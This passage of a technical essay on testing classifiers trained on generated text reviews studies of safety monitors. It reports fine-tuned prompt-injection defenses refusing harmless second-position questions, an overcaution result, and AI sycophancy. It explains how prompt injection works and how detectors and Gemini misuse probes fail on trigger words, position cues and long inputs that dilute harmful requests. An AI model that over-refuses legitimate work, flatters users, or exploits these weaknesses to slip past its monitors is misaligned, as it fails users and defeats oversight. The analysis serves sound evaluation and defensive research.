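The 50% follows from the design, because each hypothesis appears once as a contradiction and once with another label. The check is still worth running on any set of matched items, because a developer could upset the balance by, for example, dropping disputed items one at a time instead of in pairs.

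The check only covers phrases in the hypothesis, though, and the premises may contain a new cue. People wrote the original premises and GPT-5-mini wrote the new ones, so when the hypothesis contains "nobody is" and the premise is machine-written, the label is never contradiction. A classifier trained on the premises alone could show how easy it is to detect the machine-written ones. GPT-5-mini was also one of the two judges, so the labels depend partly on a model's assessment of its own output, although Román Jaimes also did some checking by hand.

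The same method works for sycophancy if the developer keeps the reply constant and changes the user's claim. "You clearly know your geography! Yes, it's Sydney" is sycophantic if the user has said that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and honest if the user has said that it is the capital of New South Wales. Because the reply is the same in both cases, none of its features can predict the label, including features the developer hasn't thought of. These pairs contain no corrections, so the set still needs warm replies that tell the user they are wrong.

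A test set written by the same generator as the training data can hide a shortcut. Suppose the generator uses the word "actually" in most of its honest replies, both warm and cool. A detector that relies on this word would correctly classify most of the warm honest replies without comparing them with the user's claim, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it detects sycophancy. Writing some of the test items by hand, or with a different model and different prompts, reduces this risk. The developer can also run a word-count audit on the test set.

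### Reading the false-positive rate

Before running the test, the developer sets the detector's threshold using other data, for example at the value that flags 3% of ordinary honest replies. If they chose it after seeing the results, they could make the false-positive rate as low as they liked, but the detector would miss more sycophantic replies.

Suppose the test contains 200 warm honest replies and the detector flags 60 of them. The false-positive rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 37%. This interval assumes that the replies are independent. If they came from 20 templates with ten versions each, and the detector treated all versions of a template alike, the test would effectively have only 20 observations, and the interval would run from about 15% to 52%.

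The false-positive rate in real use will also differ, because not every honest reply is warm. If 40% are warm, as in the earlier example, and the detector flags 3% of the cool ones, its overall false-positive rate is about 14%. This assumes that real warm replies are like those in the test.

The 30% can't show why the detector flagged those replies. The next table gives invented results for four detectors, each tested on 200 false claims with one reply of each kind per claim. Each entry is the number of replies flagged out of 200.

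| Detector | Warm, honest | Cool, honest | Warm, sycophantic | Cool, sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies partly on warmth | 60 | 6 | 190 | 110 |
| Has too low a threshold | 60 | 56 | 198 | 196 |
| Flags 30% at random | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the detectors have the same false-positive rate on warm honest replies, but only one of them relies on warmth. That detector flags ten times as many warm honest replies as cool ones, and it misses 45% of the cool sycophantic replies but only 5% of the warm ones. The detector with the low threshold flags warm and cool honest replies about equally often and catches nearly all the sycophantic ones.

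A detector that flags nothing scores perfectly on the honest replies. SiftNinja, a commercial detector, came close to this in Röttger and colleagues' HateCheck tests, getting 87% of the harmless cases right but only 9% of the hateful ones. The researchers had counted even its mildest category of hate as a flag, so the result isn't due to their setting the threshold too high.

A good score across all four cells would not prove that the detector has learned the property. Gardner and colleagues say contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that they can reveal weaknesses in a model but cannot show that it has none.

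### Comparing rankings

A badly placed threshold can also affect one kind of honest reply more than another, which looks much like a shortcut. The developer can check for this by comparing the scores themselves. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) developed measures that do this for toxic-comment detectors in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, to find out whether mentioning a group such as Muslims raised a comment's score.

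Three of their measures are AUROCs, each calculated on part of the data. They apply directly to the sycophancy grid, with warmth replacing the mention of a group. The table shows all three for the linear probe from the theory section. In that example, the shift from warmth was three times as long as the shift from sycophancy, and individual replies had a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

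| Positives | Negatives | Name of the measure | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, sycophantic | Warm, honest | Subgroup | 0.59 |
| Cool, sycophantic | Warm, honest | Background positive, subgroup negative | 0.04 |
| Warm, sycophantic | Cool, honest | Background negative, subgroup positive | 0.99 |

The last row compares the two cells that make up most of the generated data, so 0.99 is roughly what an in-distribution test would give. The 0.04 means that a warm honest reply gets a higher score than a cool sycophantic one 96% of the time, and no threshold can correct that. For hate speech, *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) explains that a low value of this measure means the classifier confuses harmless comments that mention a group with hateful comments that don't.

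Suppose another detector gives cool honest replies scores of 0.1 to 0.2, warm honest replies 0.3 to 0.5, and all sycophantic replies more than 0.6. With a threshold of 0.4, it would flag many warm honest replies and no cool ones. With a threshold of 0.55, it would make no errors. All three AUROCs are 1. Borkan and colleagues call this a small score shift. In a large shift, no single threshold separates the classes. This detector responds to warmth but doesn't use it in place of sycophancy, so the developer only needs to move the threshold. To detect a small shift, Borkan and colleagues use two further measures, which compare negatives with other negatives and positives with other positives.

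### Counting pairs

If the items are matched, the developer can also count the pairs in which the detector gets both members right. Gardner and colleagues use the term "contrast consistency" for the share of contrast sets with no errors. For warmth, the most revealing pair is a warm honest reply and a cool sycophantic reply to the same claim. A detector that follows only warmth gets both members of every such pair wrong, and one that flags everything or nothing never gets both right. Random guessing gets both right in at most 25% of pairs on average.

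The separate scores for the two kinds of reply do not determine this figure. In the example, the detector that relies partly on warmth gets 140 of the warm honest replies and 110 of the cool sycophantic ones right. It could get both replies right in anywhere from 50 to 110 pairs, depending on how many of its errors fall on the same claims.

Gardner and colleagues' clearest result comes from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The parser had to decide which word a phrase attaches to, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". It got 65% of the original attachments and 46% of the edited ones right, but it got both right in only 17% of pairs. It mostly chose the same kind of attachment whatever came after the preposition. On film reviews, BERT got 94% of the originals and 84% of the edited versions right, and it got both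 right in 78% of pairs.

Consistency is always lower than accuracy unless errors come in pairs, so a gap between the two is weak evidence of a shortcut. On Román Jaimes's contrast set, a model trained on ordinary SNLI data scored 81.6% on accuracy and 63.5% on consistency. Román Jaimes interprets the gap as a sign that the model is often right for the wrong reasons. But if errors were spread at random, an accuracy of 81.6% would give a consistency of about 67%, which would account for most of the gap. The model trained on hypotheses alone had a consistency of zero, as it must when both members of a pair contain the same hypothesis. Its accuracy was 49.3%, just below the 50% maximum for such a model on these pairs.

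## What borderline negatives revealed in safety classifiers

Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to catch harmful requests, and researchers have tested several of these classifiers on harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. Many of the classifiers, including some that had scored almost perfectly on in-distribution tests, flagged a large share of these texts.

### Probes for malicious prompts

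Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes that sort prompts into malicious and benign. Each probe used a chatbot model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The models were from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each probe, Wang and colleagues combined one public dataset of malicious prompts with one of ordinary prompts and held back 20% for testing. Every probe was more than 98% accurate on this in-distribution test.

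Each class came from its own dataset, so any difference between the two datasets predicted the label. Using one prompt to generate positives and another to generate negatives creates the same problem. To test how well wording alone predicted the label, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on single words and short runs of words. These scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Probes on the first layer of three of the models, where very little processing has happened, scored 94% to 98%. The cues were therefore strong and easy to extract, but these results don't show that the original probes relied on them.

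Wang and colleagues then made borderline negatives by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

The probes' accuracy on these cleaned prompts was between 8% and 37%. Wang and colleagues explain that the correct label for a cleaned prompt is benign, so an accuracy of 8% means that the probe wrongly flagged 92% of the harmless prompts. The paper is confusing on this point because they write in an earlier table caption that the probes "maintain high accuracy on cleaned malicious content". An accuracy of 8% would be a good result if it were the share of cleaned prompts that a probe flagged. The table gives the false-positive rates for probes on three models, by the dataset that supplied the benign training examples.

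| Source of the cleaned prompts | Benign examples from Alpaca | Benign examples from Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 74–79% | 71–79% |
| HarmBench | 64–79% | 70–75% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 78–89% | 63–81% |
| JailbreakBench | 91–92% | 82–87% |

GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, changing the sentence frame but keeping the content harmless. The false-positive rate fell to between 0% and 17%, so the probes had mostly been reacting to the frame. Some of the drop may have come from removing odd wording. Wang and colleagues had asked for replacement words that looked or sounded like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and GPT-4o probably removed some of these oddities when it reworded the prompts.

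The rates for cleaned prompts may also be too high. Wang and colleagues report no human check that these prompts were harmless. And the test seems to have included edited versions of training prompts, which a probe is likely to flag more readily than new prompts with the same structure. Two probes scored 25.0% and 25.5% on HarmBench, and a gap that small requires well over 100 test prompts. The researchers used at most 500 prompts from each dataset, so a 20% test set could have contained at most 100.

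The choice of classifier made little difference. On one of the models, logistic regression and a small neural network also labelled only 23% to 30% of cleaned prompts correctly.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harmfulness but that the probes fail to use this knowledge. When they asked three of the models whether a prompt was malicious, the answers were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. However, they report these scores only for the original datasets, where the wording also reveals the label. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have tested the argument better.

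### Questions and commands

Wang and colleagues also trained probes on Alpaca and one of two malicious datasets, ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTailsEval, then tested them on HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes recognised between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts. Random guessing would give 50%, so the probes must have learned something that made them more likely to misclassify these prompts.

One possible cue is whether the prompt is a question or a command. Alpaca consists mostly of commands and the two malicious training sets mostly of questions, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain mostly commands. A probe that had learned to treat questions as malicious would do well on the in-distribution test but classify nearly all of HarmBench and AdvBench as benign. This is an inference from the form of the datasets, and Wang and colleagues did not test it.

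It can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly contains many harmless questions and the same probes flagged only 5% to 21% of its prompts. Topic or length could have contributed too. The researchers could check by running these probes on SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions, two sets of ordinary questions used elsewhere in the study.

The same doubt applies to Wang and colleagues' result on XSTest, the set of safe questions with alarming words described in the previous section. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions, which they attribute to the alarming words. That is plausible, but without the false-positive rate for ordinary questions, it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the words and how much from the question form.

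### Trigger words in prompt injection detectors

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a chatbot will read, hoping the chatbot follows them instead of its developer's. Attackers often use words such as "ignore", but a programmer might also ask whether they can ignore a warning in their code. A detector that relies on such trigger words will flag the programmer's question.

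Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test of this called NotInject. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise rated the rest, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts, a third each with one, two and three trigger words. The researchers checked every text by hand.

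The table shows how often each detector flagged these texts, ordinary harmless texts, and real attacks. InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. GPT-4o is a general language model that they prompted to act as a detector, and Llama Guard 3 is a large language model built to detect harmful content.

| Detector | NotInject | Ordinary harmless texts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99% | 73% | 97% |
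| Deepset | 95% | 66% | 92% |
| Fmops | 94% | 65% | 94% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43% | 14% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 9% | 79% |
| LakeraGuard | 12% | 9% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 5% | 28% |
| InjecGuard | 13% | 14% | 77% |

Every text in NotInject is harmless. ProtectAIv2, the best of the four open detectors, labelled 57% of the texts correctly, and the other three got between 1% and 6% right. Li and Liu write in their abstract that existing detectors drop to about 60% accuracy on NotInject, close to random guessing, but this describes only ProtectAIv2. The comparison with guessing is also unhelpful, because a detector that flags nothing would score 100%.

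PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops flag about two thirds or more of ordinary harmless texts, so they would make many of their errors on NotInject even without the trigger words. ProtectAIv2 shows a clearer sign of a shortcut, since its false-positive rate is three times as high on NotInject as on ordinary texts. Llama Guard 3 has the best score on NotInject, but it misses most attacks.

To train InjecGuard, Li and Liu first fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small pretrained language model, on 20 public datasets. They gave the resulting detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so they took any flagged token as a sign of bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens, added the texts to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch. The developer of a sycophancy detector could likewise run it on isolated phrases such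 as "Great question!" to look for cues that trigger it.

Li and Liu report that InjecGuard surpasses the best open detector, ProtectAIv2, by 30.8%. This is a relative gain. InjecGuard's average accuracy on attacks, ordinary texts and NotInject was 83.5%, about 20 percentage points above ProtectAIv2's 63.8%. The published version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives the relative gain as 30.4%.

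The retraining clearly had some effect, but the improvement on NotInject probably exaggerates it. The same model wrote NotInject and the 1,000 added texts, using the same prompt, so NotInject is close to an in-distribution test for InjecGuard, even though Li and Liu emphasise that their method does not train on it. Adding these texts lowered the false-positive rate by 23 percentage points on NotInject and by 4 points on ordinary harmless texts from other sources.

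### Position, trigger words and topic

Developers can also fine-tune the chatbot itself to resist prompt injection, without a separate classifier. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) mainly studied such chatbots in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, comparing the ordinary versions of Llama 3 and Mistral with versions fine-tuned by two methods, StruQ and SecAlign. These chatbots don't produce a label, so the equivalent of a false positive is a harmless request that the model refuses to answer.

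Injected instructions tend to come after the legitimate ones in a prompt, so a model could learn to use position as a cue for injection. Li, Yu and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in the same prompt and checked whether the model answered both. The table shows the refusal rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Question in first position | Question in second position |
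|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6% | 90% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 90% |

Li, Yu and colleagues counted any response without a recognisable answer as a "refusal", so the figures include questions that the model skipped. The results for Llama 3 are also harder to interpret because its prompt placed the second question in a separate slot labelled "input". StruQ trains a model to follow the instructions in one slot and treat the text in another as data, and SecAlign extends the same idea, so the developers may have wanted the model to ignore a question in the input slot.

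The Mistral prompt had both questions in one message, which makes its results stronger evidence that the fine-tuned models rely on position. Li, Yu and colleagues also tried prompts with five questions. The StruQ version of Mistral answered the second and later questions far less often than the first, while the ordinary version answered all five at about the same rate.

To test the effect of trigger words, the researchers asked the chatbots whether each of the 113 NotInject texts with three trigger words was an attack. The fine-tuned chatbots wrongly flagged 0% to 16% of them. The researchers also tested five separate detectors, whose false-positive rates ranged from 11.5% to 88%.

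The abstract claims that inserting a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. LakeraGuard shows the largest increase in the results, flagging 9.1% of ordinary safe prompts and 58.5% of the NotInject texts. But the two sets contain different texts, and each NotInject text in the comparison has three trigger words.

Deleting the trigger words from the NotInject texts and rerunning the detectors gives a better estimate. ProtectAIv2's false-positive rate fell from 54% to 24%, so trigger words account for more than half of its errors on these texts. LakeraGuard's rate fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, and the other three detectors' rates fell by between 1 and 10 percentage points. Something else about the texts must make LakeraGuard flag them. The deletions may also have left awkward sentences that look suspicious.

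Li and Liu reported that LakeraGuard flagged 12% of all 339 texts, or about 42, but in the later study it flagged about 66 of the 113 texts with three trigger words. Those 113 texts are part of the 339, so the service or its settings probably changed between the studies. A result for a commercial detector may therefore describe only one version of it.

Third, Li, Yu and colleagues claim that the fine-tuned models do badly on unfamiliar topics. They report accuracy drops of up to 40% in the abstract, but the largest drop in average accuracy over three exams is 18.8 percentage points, from 31.6% to 12.8%. Five of the six averages also match those from the two-question experiment, so the data seem to be largely the same, and the drop could come from position as easily as from topic.

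### Whether recent detectors have lost the shortcut

Some recent detectors do much better on XSTest than Wang and colleagues' probes. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduced LR-Guard, a detector that flags 4.0% of XSTest's safe prompts and 95.5% of the unsafe ones.

LR-Guard is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt defines "safe" and "unsafe", and its training encourages it to compare harmless and harmful interpretations of each prompt it classifies. Its low false-positive rate fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning with the target property named in the prompt works better than a probe. But LR-Guard was also trained on different data from the probes, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the low rate.

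LR-Guard's 4.0% error rate is 10 errors on 250 safe prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7%. The larger study presents this rate as an improvement on the 4.8% of ARBITER, the detector LR-Guard learned from, but the difference is only two prompts.

A low score may mean that LR-Guard takes context into account, or that it was trained on XSTest prompts or similar ones. The test has been public since 2023, so its prompts could have entered the data used to train newer language models. Developers also know its ten types of safe prompt and can write similar training examples. Islam and colleagues' results don't show whether either happened with LR-Guard. Testing it on new prompts of the same types, with different alarming words, would help to distinguish these explanations.

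LR-Guard's false-positive rates on other datasets are mostly a little higher.

| Dataset | Safe prompts that LR-Guard flags |
|---|---|
| XSTest | 4.0% |
| ToxicChat | 5.3% |
| WildGuardMix | 6.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 9.1% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 40.1% |

LR-Guard's training data came from WildGuardMix, so only the WildGuardMix row is an in-distribution result. LR-Guard flags 40.1% of the AEGIS 2.0 prompts, while a version that Islam and colleagues trained on AEGIS 2.0 flags 16.5% of them. Much of this gap could reflect different definitions of "unsafe" in the two datasets, though a shortcut could also contribute.

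I still think the XSTest score is fairly good evidence that LR-Guard doesn't flag prompts merely for containing an alarming word. It is weaker evidence about other cues, such as sentence frames, which XSTest was not designed to test. Islam and colleagues also did not try prompts like the cleaned ones that Wang and colleagues' probes flagged.

### Whether generated text caused the false positives

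These tests show that some safety classifiers rely on cues, but they don't show that generated training data caused this. To test that, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical classifiers, one on generated text and one on text written by people, and compare them on the same borderline negatives, which none of these studies did.

Wang and colleagues' two benign datasets allow a rough comparison of generated and human-written examples. An OpenAI language model wrote Alpaca's instructions, while employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's. Averaged over the three models and four sets of cleaned prompts, the false-positive rate was 81% for probes trained with Alpaca and 75% for those trained with Dolly. So the probes failed even when people had written the benign examples. The small difference between the rates is hard to interpret because Alpaca and Dolly differ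 in other ways, and Wang and colleagues do not say which of their malicious datasets contain generated text.

A side result in Li and Liu's study is more suggestive. Before adding the 1,000 harmless texts, they tried to improve the detector by adding 435 attacks that GPT-4o-mini had written in formats such as emails and spreadsheets. The next table shows how each addition changed the share of texts the detector flagged.

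| Training data | NotInject | Ordinary harmless texts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 25% | 21% | 70% |
| With 435 generated attacks | 36% | 19% | 76% |
| With 435 generated attacks and 1,000 generated harmless texts | 13% | 14% | 77% |

The 435 attacks made up less than 3% of the positives, but they raised the false-positive rate on NotInject by 11 percentage points. The rate on ordinary harmless texts fell slightly, so the detector had not just become more likely to flag text in general.

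The detector may have begun to associate GPT-4o-mini's style with attacks, because GPT-4o-mini had written NotInject and 435 of the positives but none of the negatives added at that stage. If so, adding 1,000 harmless texts by GPT-4o-mini would have reversed the association. But the generated attacks may instead have contained more trigger words, which would also raise the rate on NotInject and leave ordinary texts mostly unaffected.

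Li and Liu did not test these explanations against each other. They could do so by having people write harmless texts with the same trigger words. If the detector had learned GPT-4o-mini's style, the 435 attacks should raise the false-positive rate on NotInject much more than on the human-written texts. If it had learned the trigger words, both rates should rise.

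## Tests on text the generator did not write

A developer can find out how a classifier will do in real use by testing it on text that people wrote. This tests every cue at once, including those nobody suspected. But a bad result is harder to interpret than one on borderline negatives, because a shortcut is only one possible cause. The real texts may cover topics that the generator never wrote about, the people who labelled them may define the property differently, or the threshold may be in the wrong place.

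### Generated and real training data compared

Li and colleagues, whose film-review prompts appeared in the first section, made this comparison in 2023 for ten classification tasks. For each task, they trained one BERT classifier on texts generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on an equal number of real texts, then tested both on real texts. To rank the tasks by subjectivity, they showed crowd workers two tasks at a time and asked which was more objective. The table gives BERT's accuracy on seven of the tasks, from the least to the most subjective.

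| Task | Trained on real texts | Trained on generated texts | Trained on generated texts, with real examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95% | 89% | 92% |
| Film reviews | 88% | 82% | 81% |
| Spam | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Irony in tweets | 74% | 64% | 82% |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 90% | 51% | 65% |
| Financial sentiment | 85% | 61% | 74% |
| Humour | 97% | 62% | 87% |

On the four least subjective tasks, classifiers trained on generated text scored 4 to 6 percentage points lower than those trained on real text, and on the other six they scored 24 points lower on average. Putting real examples in the prompt usually narrowed the gap, and on irony the resulting classifier scored higher than the one trained on real tweets.

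Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not produce the full range of human humour or sarcasm. Their measurements partly support this, since the generated texts were less varied than the real ones, especially on the subjective tasks.

Li and colleagues' annotation data suggest a further explanation. They had crowd workers label a sample of the real texts and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.06 for humour and 0.01 for sarcasm, yet BERT trained on real texts matched the datasets' labels 97% and 90% of the time. A classifier that predicts labels people can hardly agree on is probably using artefacts of the real dataset. A classifier trained on generated text cannot learn those artefacts, which may explain part of its lower performance. Careless workers could also explain the low agreement, although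 Li and colleagues excluded those who failed an attention check.

Judging whether a reply goes along with a false claim is fairly objective, so a sycophancy detector might lose closer to 5 points than to 35. This estimate is rough because it comes from one 2023 model with simple prompts. The detector could also lose little on average but a lot on warm, honest replies.

### Separating the text from the labels

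A generated dataset can differ from real data both in its texts and in how the labels relate to them. A developer with plenty of unlabelled real text can avoid the first difference by using a language model only to label it. Lu and Smith (2025) tested this approach in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, with two small Qwen2.5 models as labellers. They compared RoBERTa trained on the resulting labels with RoBERTa trained on the datasets' original labels.

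| Task | Original labels | Labels from the 3B model | Labels from the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
| Political manifestos | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| Toxic tweets | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% |

On film reviews, using the models' labels lowered scores by less than one point. Li and colleagues used the same collection of reviews, and RoBERTa scored 7.7 points lower when GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the texts as well as the labels. Most of that loss therefore probably came from the texts, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different language models and training procedures. On the manifestos, wrong labels alone lowered scores by 12 to 18 points, so training on real text does not protect a classifier from a poor labeller.

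More data does not correct a labeller's systematic mistakes, just as it does not correct a generator's biases. In Lu and Smith's experiments, accuracy stopped improving earlier with the models' labels than with the original labels.

### Real comments with a model's labels

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer language models and German TikTok comments about immigration. They wanted to detect hostility towards immigrants, as distinct from criticism of immigration policy. They trained some classifiers on 3,800 comments labelled by people and others on 24,774 labelled by GPT-5.2, then tested them all on comments with labels from several people.

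Hakimi and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models, and GPT-5.2's labels led to better classifiers for three of them, at about a tenth of the cost. Both sets of classifiers made similar kinds of error, with about 2.1 false positives for every positive they missed.

However, the models and people differed widely on one topic, which these totals do not show. GPT-5.2 labelled 49 percentage points more of the comments about border control as hostile than people did, and Qwen3.5, a second language model, labelled 55 points more. Hakimi and colleagues think that words about borders often occur in negative comments, and that the models label such comments hostile whatever the commenter's stance. A classifier could learn this shortcut from the labels even though no generator wrote the text. But Hakimi and colleagues measured the gap in the labels, not in the classifiers' output, and the topic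 was too small to affect the overall scores.

The gap may also come from the instructions. The annotation guidelines, which people and models both received, list calls for stricter borders among the ways a comment can portray immigrants negatively. GPT-5.2 may have applied this more literally than the human annotators did. They also found the topic difficult, and any two of them agreed on only 61% of comments about border control, compared with 80% of all comments. The apparent shortcut may therefore be partly a disagreement about what counts as a negative portrayal.

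The wording of the labelling prompt had a clearer effect. The main prompt asked GPT-5.2 whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, separately, whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. With a single question about hostility, GPT-5.2 labelled 30% of the comments hostile, compared with 22% under the main prompt. On comments about welfare, the gap between GPT-5.2 and people was 29 points with one question and 1 point with two. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that separate questions break the link between immigration vocabulary and negative tone. But the single-question prompt also counted opposition to immigration policy as hostility, so part of the improvement probably came from a better definition.

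### Probes for high-stakes messages

The closest published case to the sycophancy detector is a set of probes trained only on generated text that did fairly well on other text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a chatbot's output could contribute to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice.

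When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results depended too much on particular words, so they had it write the messages in pairs. GPT-4o first described a high-stakes situation and a low-stakes one in the same domain, with the same kind of people. It then wrote a message for each, with instructions to make the two as similar as possible, matching tone, language, format and approximate length. In one pair, residents of a coastal town ask how to prove that a chemical plant is dumping waste, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a composting project. Both messages are anxious questions about the environment, so a classifier can't tell them apart by anxiety or broad topic. The equivalent for sycophancy would be to ask for a warm sycophantic reply and a warm honest one together.

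GPT-4o then rated every message for stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those rated 4 to 7. They also trained a word-count classifier and removed messages dominated by its most predictive words, such as "minor" and "trivial". They report that a word-count classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data, but don't specify whether they measured this before or after removing those messages. If it was after, the remaining messages still contained words that strongly predicted the label.

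The outside tests came from six existing datasets:

- conversations with chatbots about harmful requests
- prompts written to provoke harmful answers
- medical reports
- conversations between doctors and patients
- social media posts about mental health
- conversations in which a chatbot uses software tools

The last of these was itself generated, but by a different process. Average text length ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 in the generated test set.

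The best probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on generated messages and an average of about 0.92 on the outside datasets. A simple classifier based on word statistics did much worse on those datasets, so the probes had learned more than a list of words.

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it found only 43% of the high-stakes messages. The best language model baseline found 55%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, and most of them allow far more false alarms than a developer would accept. If the scores of both classes followed normal distributions with equal spread, a drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.916 would reduce recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 83% to 35%.

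### What caused the drop

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 difficult messages by hand. One was from someone who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit and wondered if that was wrong. The probe classified it as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". That word was among the strongest signs of high stakes in their word-count analysis of the training data, so an audit could have predicted this failure. Conversely, phrases like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score when the stakes were high. The researchers report examples rather than rates, so it is unclear how common such errors are.

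These shortcuts probably explain only part of the drop on the outside datasets, which seem to be difficult in themselves. When the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B, the model that supplied the activations, to classify the messages, it had an average AUROC of 0.929. It could not have learned cues from GPT-4o's messages, yet it did only slightly better than the probes, which averaged 0.916.

Some of the errors seem to have other causes. On the mental health posts, the probes flagged short messages that contain little information, such as "What's the schedule?" On the conversations with software tools, they missed cases whose stakes depended on the setting. For example, a routine request for a share price matters more when a trading company uses the chatbot. A probe could make these errors even if it had learned the right rule for GPT-4o's messages.

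The probes also mostly gave outside messages lower probabilities of being high-stakes than GPT-4o's labels justified. A developer who had set the threshold on generated messages would therefore have missed more real positives than expected. This underestimation cannot explain the fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.92, but it would further reduce performance in real use.

Real use may also be harder than these tests because McKenzie and colleagues again discarded the messages that GPT-4o found ambiguous, which probably removed many borderline negatives. GPT-4o labelled the outside datasets too, so a probe could score well by learning GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. The researchers checked 20 messages from each dataset by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time, so its labels were at least reasonable.

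Adding 32 labelled messages from the outside datasets to the training data clearly improved the probes, and with more of them the probes overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. This suggests that the activations contained the relevant information and that the probes trained on generated text had not fully used it.

### Longer inputs

Google uses probes to catch attempts to misuse its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data were mostly attack prompts collected by security experts and samples of real traffic, with little generated text. The results therefore provide little evidence about generators, but they show what can go wrong when the training text is real.

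The training prompts were short, but Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens. To make long test prompts, the researchers added large amounts of code to short harmful and harmless prompts. They also tested short borderline negatives, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The next table shows six of their 16 classifiers. The first three columns of figures are false-positive rates, and the last two are the shares of attacks each classifier missed.

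| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts | Borderline negatives | Ordinary long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 11% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 6% | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 0.7% | 7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |
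| Probe design from an automated search | 0.1% | 5% | 1.7% | 10% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14% | 0.7% | 9% | 6% |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack because a short harmful request barely changes an average over several hundred thousand tokens. The probe based on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, since a few of so many tokens are likely to score high by chance. Using short windows avoided most errors of both kinds.

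Both probes may have learned a good rule for individual tokens, but their methods of combining the token scores don't work on long inputs, so neither failure comes from a shortcut. A sycophancy detector trained on three-sentence replies could fail the same way on a three-page reply with one sycophantic sentence, even if its training data had no link between tone and label.

### Whether borderline negatives predict errors on ordinary text

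Kramár and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of whether classifiers that fail on borderline negatives also fail on ordinary text. Across all 16 classifiers, the false-positive rate on borderline negatives has a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the rate on ordinary short prompts and about −0.2 with the rate on ordinary long prompts. The probe that flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts had one of the lowest false-positive rates on borderline negatives.

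This is weak evidence either way. The rates on borderline negatives fit a test set of about 149 prompts (6.71% is 10 out of 149), so a difference of a few points between classifiers could be chance. Many of the classifiers are also variants of one design. The correlation of 0.4 may not reflect a shared weakness, since a low threshold raises both rates.

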